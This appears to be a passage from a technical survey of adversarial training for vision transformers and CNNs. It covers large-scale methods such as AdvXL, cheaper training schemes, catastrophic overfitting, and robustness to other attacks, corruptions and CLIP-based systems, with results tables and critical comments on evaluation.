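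The optimiser made a large difference to the ViT. Wu and colleagues used Lion, which updates each weight by the sign of a running average of its gradients. When they trained ViT-B/2 with SGD at the WideResNet's learning rate, it reached only 75.1% clean accuracy. But switching a WideResNet-28-10 from SGD to Lion raised its robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the optimiser alone does not explain the ViTs' results.

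On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, ViT-B/2 scored 42.74% and WideResNet-70-16 scored 42.67% after 2,000 epochs. ViT-L/2 reached 44.07% after 6,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, ViT-B/2 scored 85.40% and the WideResNet scored 84.86% after 2,000 epochs.

### AdvXL: adversarial training on web images

ImageNet photographs are much larger than CIFAR images, so adversarial training on billions of them would normally require too much compute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made it feasible with AdvXL, a two-stage method introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

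1. In a long first stage, the model trains on small images, usually 112 by 112 pixels, with one-step attacks.
2. In a short second stage, it trains on 224 by 224 images with PGD-3.

A 112 by 112 image has 49 patches instead of 196, which cuts the computation to about a quarter. One-step attacks halve the remaining computation, because each image needs two forward and backward passes instead of four. On ImageNet-1K at ℓ∞ 4/255, a ViT-B/16 had 39.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD after the first stage, and twenty epochs of the second stage raised this to 52.5%. Using full-sized images in both stages gave 54.5%, so the small images lowered accuracy by two points.

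Web images come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL handles this with the text encoder from a CLIP model, a network that turns a caption into a vector. The encoder stays fixed, and the image model learns to produce a vector that matches the caption's. For a batch of n images with vectors u₁ to uₙ and caption vectors t₁ to tₙ, all of length 1, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right]$$

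where τ is a learned scale. The loss is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch, and each caption is closest to its own image. The attack changes the pixels to raise this loss, which pushes the image's vector away from its caption and towards other captions. The size of the text encoder made almost no difference to the results.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested several combinations of model, data and training length. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet under 20-step PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255. LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images from the web.

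| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16, ImageNet-1K only | 52.5% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14, ImageNet-1K only | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| Add ImageNet-21K, same model and number of images processed | 54.7% | 56.1% |
| Process three times as many images in the first stage | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14, with ImageNet-21K | 58.3% | 60.5% |
| Replace ImageNet-21K with LAION-400M and train longer | 58.3% | 62.2% |

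The larger ViT-H/14 gained almost nothing over ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1K but gained 2.2 points when ImageNet-21K was available. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 scaling law, in which model size and data size should grow together. These comparisons do not fully separate the effects of model size and data, because the ViT-H/14 runs also used two-step attacks in the first stage, and the run with ImageNet-21K used smaller images. The gain from LAION-400M reflects both new data and about three times as much training.

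The largest model, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters and trained on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. It processed 5.12 billion images at 84 by 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. It reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255. The previous best model, a Swin-L trained only on ImageNet-1K, reached 59.6% under the same attack. Training ViT-g/14 took about 12 times as much compute as training Swin-L. The last stage at 336 pixels may account for a point or two of the gain, since testing at a higher resolution had raised a large ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 57.7% to 59.4%.

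### Do ViTs gain more from data than ConvNeXt?

Wang, Li and colleagues also trained ConvNeXts with the AdvXL method. ConvNeXt was ahead on ImageNet-1K, but the ViT was ahead when both had larger models and more data. Robust accuracy is again under 20-step PGD at 4/255:

| Training data | Models | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet-1K and LAION-400M | ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt-L | 62.2% | 58.5% |

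Model size, data and training length all changed between the two rows, so the table does not show which change reversed the order. The ViT gained 9.7 points in total, but replacing ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1K alone added only 2.2.

The AdvXL method may also suit ConvNeXt poorly. Another group had trained a ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-1K alone, using full-sized images and three-step attacks throughout. It scored 58.5% under AutoAttack, usually a harder test than PGD-20, so AdvXL's ConvNeXt-L did no better despite 400 million extra images. Small training images are one possible reason. By its last stage, ConvNeXt has reduced an image's width by a factor of 32, so a 112-pixel image becomes a 3 by 3 grid, smaller than the network's 7 by 7 filters. Wang, Li and colleagues gave up on training Swin with this method because of a similar mismatch.

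Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern with generated images. They started from ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B models that DINOv3 had pre-trained on clean images, then trained them adversarially on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Training | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| Add 4 million generated images | 54.9% | 54.3% |
| Also match the diffusion model's features | 55.5% | 56.4% |

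Here the ViT was ahead without extra data, and ConvNeXt gained more from the generated images. The two studies differ in model size, pre-training and source of images. Together they suggest that extra data helps both families, and that the training method strongly influences which one benefits more.

### The best results as of late 2026

The leaderboards no longer show all the best published results. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, counted 98 models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ 8/255 in July 2026, none published after 2024. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, at 73.71%. The ViT-L/2 from Wu and colleagues was not in the top three, although its published result is higher, at 74.94% (74.97% in the paper's abstract).

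MeanSparse, another model on the leaderboard, scored higher under AutoAttack than either, at 75.28%. It adds an operation to the WideResNet-94-16 that removes small variations in its features. The apparent gain was not real, because this operation had interfered with the gradients. A version of APGD adapted to the operation lowered the score to 73.10%.

On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, RobustBench listed the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 from Wang, Pang and colleagues first, at 42.67%. The published result for ViT-L/2 is higher, at 44.07%, but the model is not on the leaderboard. Newer work on CIFAR has focused on smaller models. The best CIFAR-10 result from Huang and colleagues in 2026 was 72.03%, for a ViT-B/2.

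On ImageNet at 4/255, AdvXL's 71.0% probably remains the record. Huang and colleagues reached 56.4% in 2026, but with models less than a tenth the size of AdvXL's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) compares robust models with people. Its most robust model is the Swin-L that AdvXL had overtaken, with a listed AutoAttack accuracy of 62.3% on a random sample of 1,000 images, compared with 59.6% on RobustBench's 5,000.

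## Experiments on reducing the cost

Researchers have reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by reusing gradients, shortening the attack and skipping parts of the image. On CNNs, the earliest of these methods keep most of the robustness of PGD training under AutoAttack. The evidence for ViTs is weaker, because one-step attacks often fail on them and some of the largest reported gains shrink under AutoAttack.

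### Free training

PGD-7 training needs eight forward and backward passes for each weight update. The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues gets an attack step and a weight update from the same backward pass. It trains on each batch m times in a row, and each time it makes two changes:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y))\big)$$

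Both gradients use the weights from before the update, so each attack step is slightly out of date when the next replay uses it. Each batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one. *SORA* links this choice to universal perturbations, which fool a network on many different images. Training also makes m times fewer passes through the dataset, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

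The table gives results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255:

| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

Free training with eight replays matched the robustness of PGD-7 training in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, it reached 62.1% clean and 25.9% robust accuracy, compared with 59.9% and 22.8% for PGD-7. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses free training for all its adversarially trained models.

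### Fast training

Wong and colleagues pointed out that free training still took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet. Their "fast" training returns to a single FGSM step but starts from a random point within the budget. The step is slightly longer than the budget (10/255 for a budget of 8/255), and the method clips the result to the allowed range. Each weight update needs two forward and backward passes.

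Fast training took six minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. Much of the speed came from a short learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic, which also speed up training with other attacks. The same network trained with PGD-7 reached 50.7%, so the shorter attack lowered robust accuracy by more than five points.

Croce and Hein tested both free and fast adversarial training with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The free model had 41.5% accuracy under attack and the fast model 43.2%, compared with 44.0% for standard PGD training. Most of the robustness therefore held up under AutoAttack, although the comparison is not controlled because the fast model used a smaller network.

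*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared free and fast adversarial training on ImageNet. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, free training of a ResNet-50 took 46 hours and gave 30.7% accuracy under 100-step PGD, while fast training took 14 hours and gave 30.1%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

During one-step training, accuracy under PGD can fall to near zero within an epoch, while accuracy on the one-step examples used in training keeps rising. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which the model stays robust on its training images.

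The cause is a change in the shape of the loss surface. Let s be the fraction of the full FGSM step that an attacker takes, and suppose the loss along that direction is

$$L(s)=4s(1-s)$$

The slope of the loss at s = 0 is 4, so FGSM takes the full step to s = 1, where the loss is zero again. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches s = 0.5, where the loss is at its maximum of 1. Training on FGSM examples only lowers the loss at the end of the full step, so the network can satisfy the training objective by curving the loss surface so that the loss is low at the end of the step but still high in the middle.

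A random start makes this harder because the endpoint varies, but it does not always prevent the collapse. Wong and colleagues also checked PGD accuracy during training and stopped when it dropped. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed a penalty called GradAlign, which compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random nearby point x + η:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

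If the loss is linear within the budget, the two gradients point the same way and the penalty is zero. In the example above, the slope is 4 at s = 0 and −2 at s = 0.75, so the gradients point in opposite directions and the penalty takes its largest value, 2λ. GradAlign did not consistently help where fast training already worked. In the ImageNet tests by Wu, Gu and colleagues at 4/255, it raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered ResNet-101's by 3.1 points.

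ViTs seem especially prone to the problem. Wu, Gu and colleagues repeated the same fast training run three times and found it very unstable, with robust accuracy sometimes dropping to zero. Swin-B, which uses local attention, trained steadily. Larger models were not always more robust. At ℓ∞ 2/255, CaiT-S36 (68 million parameters) scored 52.8% under PGD-100, while CaiT-XXS24 (12 million) scored 54.3%.

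A second attack step is a simple remedy, but it raises the number of passes per update from two to three. Rebuffi and colleagues tried two one-step methods, fast training and N-FGSM (a variant with stronger random noise), while training a ViT-B on clean and adversarial ImageNet images together. Both methods gave 0% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD at 4/255. Training with two-step PGD gave 49.9%, and using five steps added only 0.4 points.

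### Dropping patches by attention

Wu, Gu and colleagues reduced the computation in each pass instead of shortening the attack. They calculated that a ViT block with p tokens of length d needs about 12pd² + 2p²d operations. For ViT-B, with 197 tokens of length 768, the first term is about 1.4 billion and the second about 60 million. Computation is therefore almost proportional to the number of tokens, so removing a tenth of them saves about a tenth of the computation.

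Removing patches at random damages the model, so their method, attention-guided adversarial training (AGAT), removes the tokens that receive the least attention. In each block, it scores token j by adding up the attention it receives from all p tokens and averaging over the h heads:

$$a_j=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{m=1}^{h}\sum_{i=1}^{p}A^{(m)}_{ij}$$

A is the matrix of softmax weights, and the average score is 1. After each block of a 12-block ViT has mixed information between the tokens, AGAT keeps the class token and about 90% of the others, so a dropped token has already influenced the rest. Only about 31% of the tokens remain by the last block. The dropped patches are mostly background, so the pixel gradients that the attack needs should change little. At test time the model uses every patch.

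The table compares AGAT with fast training and with randomly dropping 40% of the patches. Robust accuracy is measured on ImageNet under PGD-100 with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, and the hours are for eight A100 GPUs. LeViT is a ViT that starts with convolution layers.

| Model | Hours, fast | Hours, AGAT | Robust, fast | Robust, random | Robust, AGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 47 | 32 | 33.8% | 28.9% | 33.4% |
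| ViT-B | 86 | 56 | 33.4% | 30.0% | 34.8% |
| CaiT-S36 | 76 | 53 | 32.8% | 28.8% | 33.2% |
| LeViT-384 | 28 | 22 | 31.0% | 28.0% | 33.4% |

For ViT-B, AGAT reduced training from about 690 GPU-hours to 450 and raised clean accuracy from 65.2% to 67.9%. Dropping patches made fast training more stable, which may explain why the larger models improved. But the gains in robustness are small. The paper lists two results for the fast-trained ViT-B at 2/255, 50.1% and 49.3%, so a difference of one point could come from chance.

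Wu, Gu and colleagues ran several attacks separately, including APGD with two losses and Square Attack, rather than the full AutoAttack. The lowest accuracy for ViT-B at 4/255 was 34.2% with AGAT and 33.1% with fast training. The saving therefore does not depend on one weak attack, but the full AutoAttack could lower both figures. Both are also far below the 50% or more that ViT-B later reached under AutoAttack after two-step training.

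Another shortcut from fast training is to begin with smaller images. AdvXL's two-stage schedule used small images successfully with ViTs, although Wu, Gu and colleagues had earlier thought that ViTs could not use this shortcut.

### Two modes in one model

An adapter is a small set of task-specific weights in a network that otherwise shares its weights between tasks. Rebuffi and colleagues gave ViT-B one class token for a clean mode and another for an adversarial mode, as adapters that add only 768 parameters. Giving each mode its own position embeddings or normalisation weights added at least 49 times as many parameters and gave almost the same robustness.

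The main saving is in storage, since a separate robust ViT-B would need another 86 million parameters. Training takes more compute because each update needs three passes for a two-step attack and one for the clean images. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the two tokens and the shared weights together from random initialisation, so their results do not show that adding a new token can make an already trained ViT robust.

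The shared model is less robust than one trained only on adversarial images. With a weight of 0.4 on the clean loss, it reached 83.8% accuracy on clean images using one token and 52.2% under 40-step PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255 using the other. The purely adversarial model reached 76.9% on clean images and 56.2% under the same attack. Under AutoAttack combined with another targeted attack, robust accuracy fell to 49.6% for the shared model and 54.2% for the purely adversarial one.

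### Tuning the sharpest layers

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, adapt a ViT that has already had some adversarial training. They look for the layers that contribute most to overfitting, measured by how much the adversarial loss can rise when the layer's weights wᵢ change by a small amount ρ:

$$\gamma_i=\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}L_{\text{adv}}(w_i+e)-L_{\text{adv}}(w_i)\;\approx\;\rho\,\|\nabla_{w_i}L_{\text{adv}}\|_2$$

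One backward pass gives this estimate for every layer. SAFER then trains only the sharpest 5% or so of layers, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), and freezes the rest. It reselects the layers every ten epochs. The supplement to *SAFER* reports that the sharpest layers differ between models but vary little between datasets.

Results on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 0.03, slightly below 8/255, were:

| Model | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
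|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | PGD with SGD | 75.5% | 48.1% | 43.6% |
| DeiT-Ti | PGD with SAM on all layers | 77.1% | 54.5% | 45.1% |
| DeiT-Ti | SAFER on random layers | 79.2% | 65.5% | 45.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | SAFER | 82.4% | 68.5% | 50.1% |
| ViT-B | PGD with SGD | 83.2% | 53.0% | 49.1% |
| ViT-B | PGD with SAM on all layers | 84.5% | 53.6% | 51.8% |
| ViT-B | SAFER | 86.1% | 72.0% | 53.5% |

On DeiT-Ti, SAFER gained 20 points under PGD but only 6.5 under AutoAttack. On ViT-B, its lead over SAM applied to all layers was 18 points under PGD but less than two under AutoAttack. Most of the improvement under PGD therefore came from images that had adversarial examples PGD failed to find. Choosing the layers by sharpness still seems useful, because choosing them at random gave almost no benefit over SAM under AutoAttack.

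Gopal and colleagues argue that gradient masking is absent because transferred adversarial examples were weaker than white-box ones. The transferred examples were weaker when both came from the same attack, but AutoAttack examples computed on a SAFER-trained DeiT-S reduced DeiT-Ti's accuracy to 52.3%, compared with 68.5% under white-box PGD. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign of gradient masking.

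The SGD baselines also match the results in Mo and colleagues' paper to the last digit, so they probably come from that paper, which trained with ten attack steps instead of SAFER's 20.

SAFER does not save time. An epoch took 298 seconds, compared with 290 for standard PGD training. Freezing a layer avoids updating its weights, but the attack still has to backpropagate through every layer to compute gradients for the pixels.

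Gopal and colleagues also combined SAFER with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices. This raised ViT-B's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 from 60.7% to 70.2%, but they did not report AutoAttack accuracy for these models.

### Adversarial pre-training on masked images

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, changed the pre-training instead. Their method hides 75% of an image's patches and attacks the rest with one PGD step. An encoder, which later becomes the classifier, turns the visible patches into features z. A small decoder then tries to reconstruct the original, unattacked image, x. The loss is

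$$\|x_{\text{re}}-x\|^2+\lambda\,I(x+\delta,\,z)$$

where x_re is the reconstruction. The attack raises the first term. The second is the mutual information between the attacked image and its features, or how much one reveals about the other. Penalising it should discourage the encoder from keeping information about the perturbation. One argument for this penalty assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image, which is not true of PGD. After pre-training, ordinary adversarial training fine-tunes the encoder with a new classification layer.

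Xu and colleagues compared several starting points for ViT-S on ImageNet, each followed by 100 epochs of one-step adversarial training:

| Pre-training | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| Clean images | 67.0% | 33.7% |
| Masked clean images | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| Masked attacked images, no information penalty | 68.2% | 19.3% |
| MIMIR | 71.0% | 37.2% |

The 19.3% reflected catastrophic overfitting during fine-tuning, and adding a second attack step raised it to 36.9%. Most of MIMIR's benefit over no pre-training came from masking, while the attack and the penalty together contributed 1.6 points.

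With two-step attacks and 300 epochs of fine-tuning, MIMIR reached 46.1% for ViT-S and 54.3% for ViT-B. The recipe of Singh and colleagues gave 44.0% and 50.3% with the same attack and number of epochs. MIMIR's ViT-B result is almost the same as the 54.2% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached without pre-training, under a similar set of attacks. On ViTs with a convolutional stem, MIMIR and the recipe of Singh and colleagues differed by at most about 0.6 points.

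MIMIR's pre-training uses little compute for its length because the encoder processes only a quarter of the patches. Its 800 epochs, with two passes per image, take about as much compute as 400 full passes, ignoring the decoder. Adding 100 epochs of two-step fine-tuning brings the total to about 700, and ViT-B then scored 51.9% under AutoAttack. The recipe of Singh and colleagues needs about 1,200 passes to reach 50.3%, assuming 300 epochs of clean pre-training. MIMIR's saving therefore holds under AutoAttack, although starting from a downloaded clean model would reduce the total for Singh and colleagues to about 900.

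On CIFAR-10, training ViT-S from random weights for 300 epochs with ten-step attacks took 12.4 hours on four GPUs. MIMIR's pre-training took about 4.2 hours, and 100 epochs of fine-tuning should take about the same time. MIMIR raised accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 from 26.2% to 53.2%, but masked pre-training on clean images already raised it to 50.5%.

Replacing the ten-step attack with fast training during fine-tuning saved more time but lost much of the robustness. The model's accuracy was 49.2% under PGD and 35.9% under AutoAttack, a drop of 13.3 points. With ten-step fine-tuning, the drop was 3.5 points.

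### Training without input gradients

All of these methods compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026), Johnson and Rim proposed replacing the inner attack with a penalty that does not need this gradient.

Their method uses the fact that a ReLU changes only negative values. If a layer's values before the ReLU are z = (2, −3), the values after it are (2, 0), and the correction is (0, 3). For each ReLU layer, the method sends this correction through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. The result, φ, is a direction in which the network's output may be sensitive to small changes in the image. Training then adds the penalty

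$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}L\big(f(x)+\gamma\,\phi_\ell,\;p(x)\big)$$

where f(x) is the list of scores, p(x) the model's own class probabilities for the clean image, and γ a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty is small when moving the scores along these directions leaves the prediction unchanged.

Johnson and Rim tested only a small MNIST CNN with two convolutional and two linear layers. They trained it for an ℓ2 budget of 7.5% of each image's length and ran the standard AutoAttack at several budgets:

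| ℓ2 budget, share of image length | Ordinary training | Penalty | PGD-3 training | PGD-40 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 7.5% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

The paper emphasises that the penalty matches PGD training at budgets up to about 2%, but the ordinary model is almost as accurate there, so these results are weak evidence for the defence. At the training budget, the penalty improves accuracy under AutoAttack, but by less than PGD training does. The gap is larger under ℓ∞ attacks. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 70.1% with the penalty and 86.5% with PGD-3 training.

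An epoch took 12.7 seconds with the penalty and 110.5 with PGD-40. Johnson and Rim estimate 13.4 seconds for PGD-3. Compared with that estimate, the penalty shortens an epoch by about 5% but loses robustness at larger perturbation budgets. One-step training took 7.8 seconds per epoch, but they did not test its robustness.

The method would also need changes for a ViT, because it depends on ReLU layers and standard ViTs use GELU and softmax. It also needs more computation as the number of nonlinear layers grows. Johnson and Rim suggest that a similar construction could work for attention, but they have not tried it.

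## Tests beyond the training conditions: other attacks, other tasks and human judgement

A model trained on PGD examples at one ℓ∞ budget keeps part of its robustness under other norms, but loses most of its robustness when the attack budget grows to several times the training value. Training on a mix of PGD examples and clean images can also reduce errors on blurred, noisy and unusual images. Robust models still do not categorise images as people do, and when two of them disagree about an image, people do not consistently agree with either one.

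### Larger budgets and ℓ1 attacks

Robust accuracy falls quickly when perturbations exceed the training budget. A ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255 had only 30.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The XCiT-S12 from Debenedetti and colleagues, also trained on ImageNet at 4/255, had almost none at 16/255.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat studied how far ℓ1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They kept the ℓ1 budget B fixed and added a cap c on the change to any single value:

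$$\|\delta\|_1\le B,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le c$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a total budget of B = 4. Without a cap on the change to each value, an attacker could use the whole budget by changing four values over their full range. With a cap of 16/255, the attacker would have to change at least 64 values to use it all.

Ordinary models were vulnerable with or without a cap. In each of 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under a cap of 32/255 or less. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify. On ImageNet with B = 20, for example, the ℓ1 version of APGD had a success rate of 89.0% against ResNet-50 without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

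Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate considerably, even when the training used a different norm. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for the same attack at B = 4 without a cap. PreActResNet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18.

| Model | Training | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 96.0% |
| XCiT-S12 | ℓ∞ | 28.5% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 together | About 12% |
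| PreActResNet-18 | ℓ1 | 8.7% |

XCiT-S12, which Debenedetti and colleagues trained at ℓ∞ 8/255, still classified about 64% of all test images correctly under this attack. Training on ℓ1 attacks gave better protection, although the architectures also differed.

The cap also affected the robust XCiT more than the ordinary models. Even the loosest cap, 64/255, reduced APGD's success by more than 5% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attack therefore relied partly on very large changes to a few values, which ℓ∞ training never includes. This pattern depends on the attack, since another ℓ1 attack, SLIDE, lost little or no success on the ImageNet XCiT at a cap of 4/255. However, SLIDE's capped and uncapped runs used different projection methods, which makes them harder to compare.

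All these success rates are lower bounds, and some are probably too low. Against an ordinary ViT-B/16 on ImageNet at B = 20, APGD succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.8% of the time with a cap of 32/255. An uncapped attacker can use every perturbation that a capped one can, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. Each APGD figure comes from 100 steps and one start. In a separate test on ResNet-50, five starts raised the uncapped success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%.

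### Blur, noise and unusual images

Ordinary corruptions such as blur and camera noise can change pixels by much more than 4/255, although they aren't chosen to fool a particular model. ImageNet-C tests models on such corruptions by applying motion blur, snow, JPEG compression and others to ImageNet photographs. Its usual score is the mean corruption error, which averages a model's error over corruption types, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better.

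Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, used adversarial examples to improve accuracy on such images. They did not aim for resistance to attack. Because training only on adversarial examples tends to lower clean accuracy, they trained on clean and attacked images together:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

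PixelAT uses a five-step PGD attack at ℓ∞ 4/255 that picks a random label and moves the image towards it. When the attack instead raised the loss for the correct label, the ViT learned to use the perturbation as a clue to that label, a problem known as label leaking.

Their second version, pyramid adversarial training, changes the image at several scales:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x+\sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}}m_s\,\text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon_s,\varepsilon_s]}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

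At scale s, every pixel in an s by s square gets the same change in each colour channel. The limit ε_s is 6/255 at all three scales, but the multipliers m_s are 20, 10 and 1. The attack can therefore shift a 32 by 32 square by up to 120/255, a 16 by 16 square by up to 60/255 and a single pixel by up to 6/255.

The pyramid attack aims to make large changes to an image while preserving the object. A brightness change with a large ℓ2 length can leave a dog clearly visible, while a pixel-level attack of the same length could erase it. Herrmann and colleagues found that strengthening the pixel attack eventually lowered accuracy, while the pyramid attack worked best at a much larger ℓ2 length.

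Every model in the table below is a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1K with RandAugment. ImageNet-A shows objects in unusual contexts or positions, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings. The figures are accuracies, except the corruption error.

| Added to training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.9% | 52.5 | 17.5% | 38.2% | 29.1% |
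| Random pixel noise | 79.7% | 52.8 | 17.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| PixelAT | 80.4% | 47.7 | 19.2% | 45.4% | 34.4% |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.1% | 52.5 | 19.2% | 39.8% | 30.3% |
| Pyramid attack | 81.7% | 45.0 | 23.0% | 47.7% | 36.8% |

PixelAT lowered the corruption error by almost five points and slightly raised clean accuracy. The pyramid attack did better than PixelAT on every test in the table. Random noise had little effect in either form, so the benefit came from optimising the perturbations.

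These gains depend on how training treats dropout, which switches off random units in the network, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers. Many methods turn both off for attacked images. Herrmann and colleagues applied the same random choices to the clean and attacked copies of an image. With the pyramid attack, this raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 81.7% compared with turning dropout off for the attacked copies, but lowered accuracy on the unusual images in ImageNet-R from 52.3% to 47.7%.

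PixelAT's effect on clean accuracy also depended on model size and augmentation. On the much smaller ViT-Ti/16, it lowered clean accuracy from 64.3% to 62.8% with stronger RandAugment but raised it from 63.6% to 64.7% with weaker RandAugment. Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar pattern for robust accuracy, with heavy augmentation making adversarial training less effective.

None of these results shows that the models resist attacks. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT with one set of weights on both clean and adversarial images, it had no robustness to PGD. Training on adversarial examples may therefore improve a model's accuracy on corrupted images and still leave it easy to attack. A separate test is needed to measure how well a ViT trained only on PGD examples handles blur and noise.

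### What fine-tuning on corruptions changes inside a ViT

A more direct way to prepare a model for blur is to train it on blurred images. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ordinary ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Despite the title, they used no PGD or other attack, so their results concern only random corruptions.

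Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, a gain well beyond chance with 1,000 test images. But training on either blur or noise made almost no difference to accuracy on images with the other. Accuracy on clean images also barely changed.

They then compared the models' internal processing. In one method, they applied the final classification layer to the class token after each earlier block to see when the correct class first ranked highest. In the fine-tuned models, this happened earlier on corrupted images, especially blurred ones.

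Gao and colleagues used another method, sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They measured how similar these features were for a clean image and its blurred copy. The similarities had nearly the same distribution before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that the model learned to use its existing features better without making them more stable. The evidence is indirect, because they trained a separate dictionary for each model and examined only one layer. PGD training, which changes a model's behaviour far more, could affect its features differently.

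### New classes and vision-language models

A robust model can also be adapted to another task. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained an XCiT-S12 on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 8/255, then adapted it to CIFAR-10 with 20 more epochs of adversarial training. The adapted model reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 56.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The same architecture reached 82.8% and 39.5% when trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights for 300 epochs. Adding generated images to the training from random weights raised robust accuracy only to 47.9%.

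Robustness matters more for CLIP models because many larger systems reuse their image encoders. CLIP can classify an image without training on the specific classes by comparing the image's vector with vectors for descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. Vision-language models such as LLaVA pass the encoder's output to a language model, which can answer questions about the image. Since the CLIP weights are public, an attacker can compute gradients through the encoder even if the rest of the system is private.

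Researchers usually make these encoders robust by adversarial fine-tuning. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) explains that adversarial pre-training from scratch takes much more computation. TeCoA, an early fine-tuning method, trains the encoder to match attacked images with the text for the correct class. PMG-AFT adds guidance from the original model, and FARE trains the encoder to give clean and attacked images similar features.

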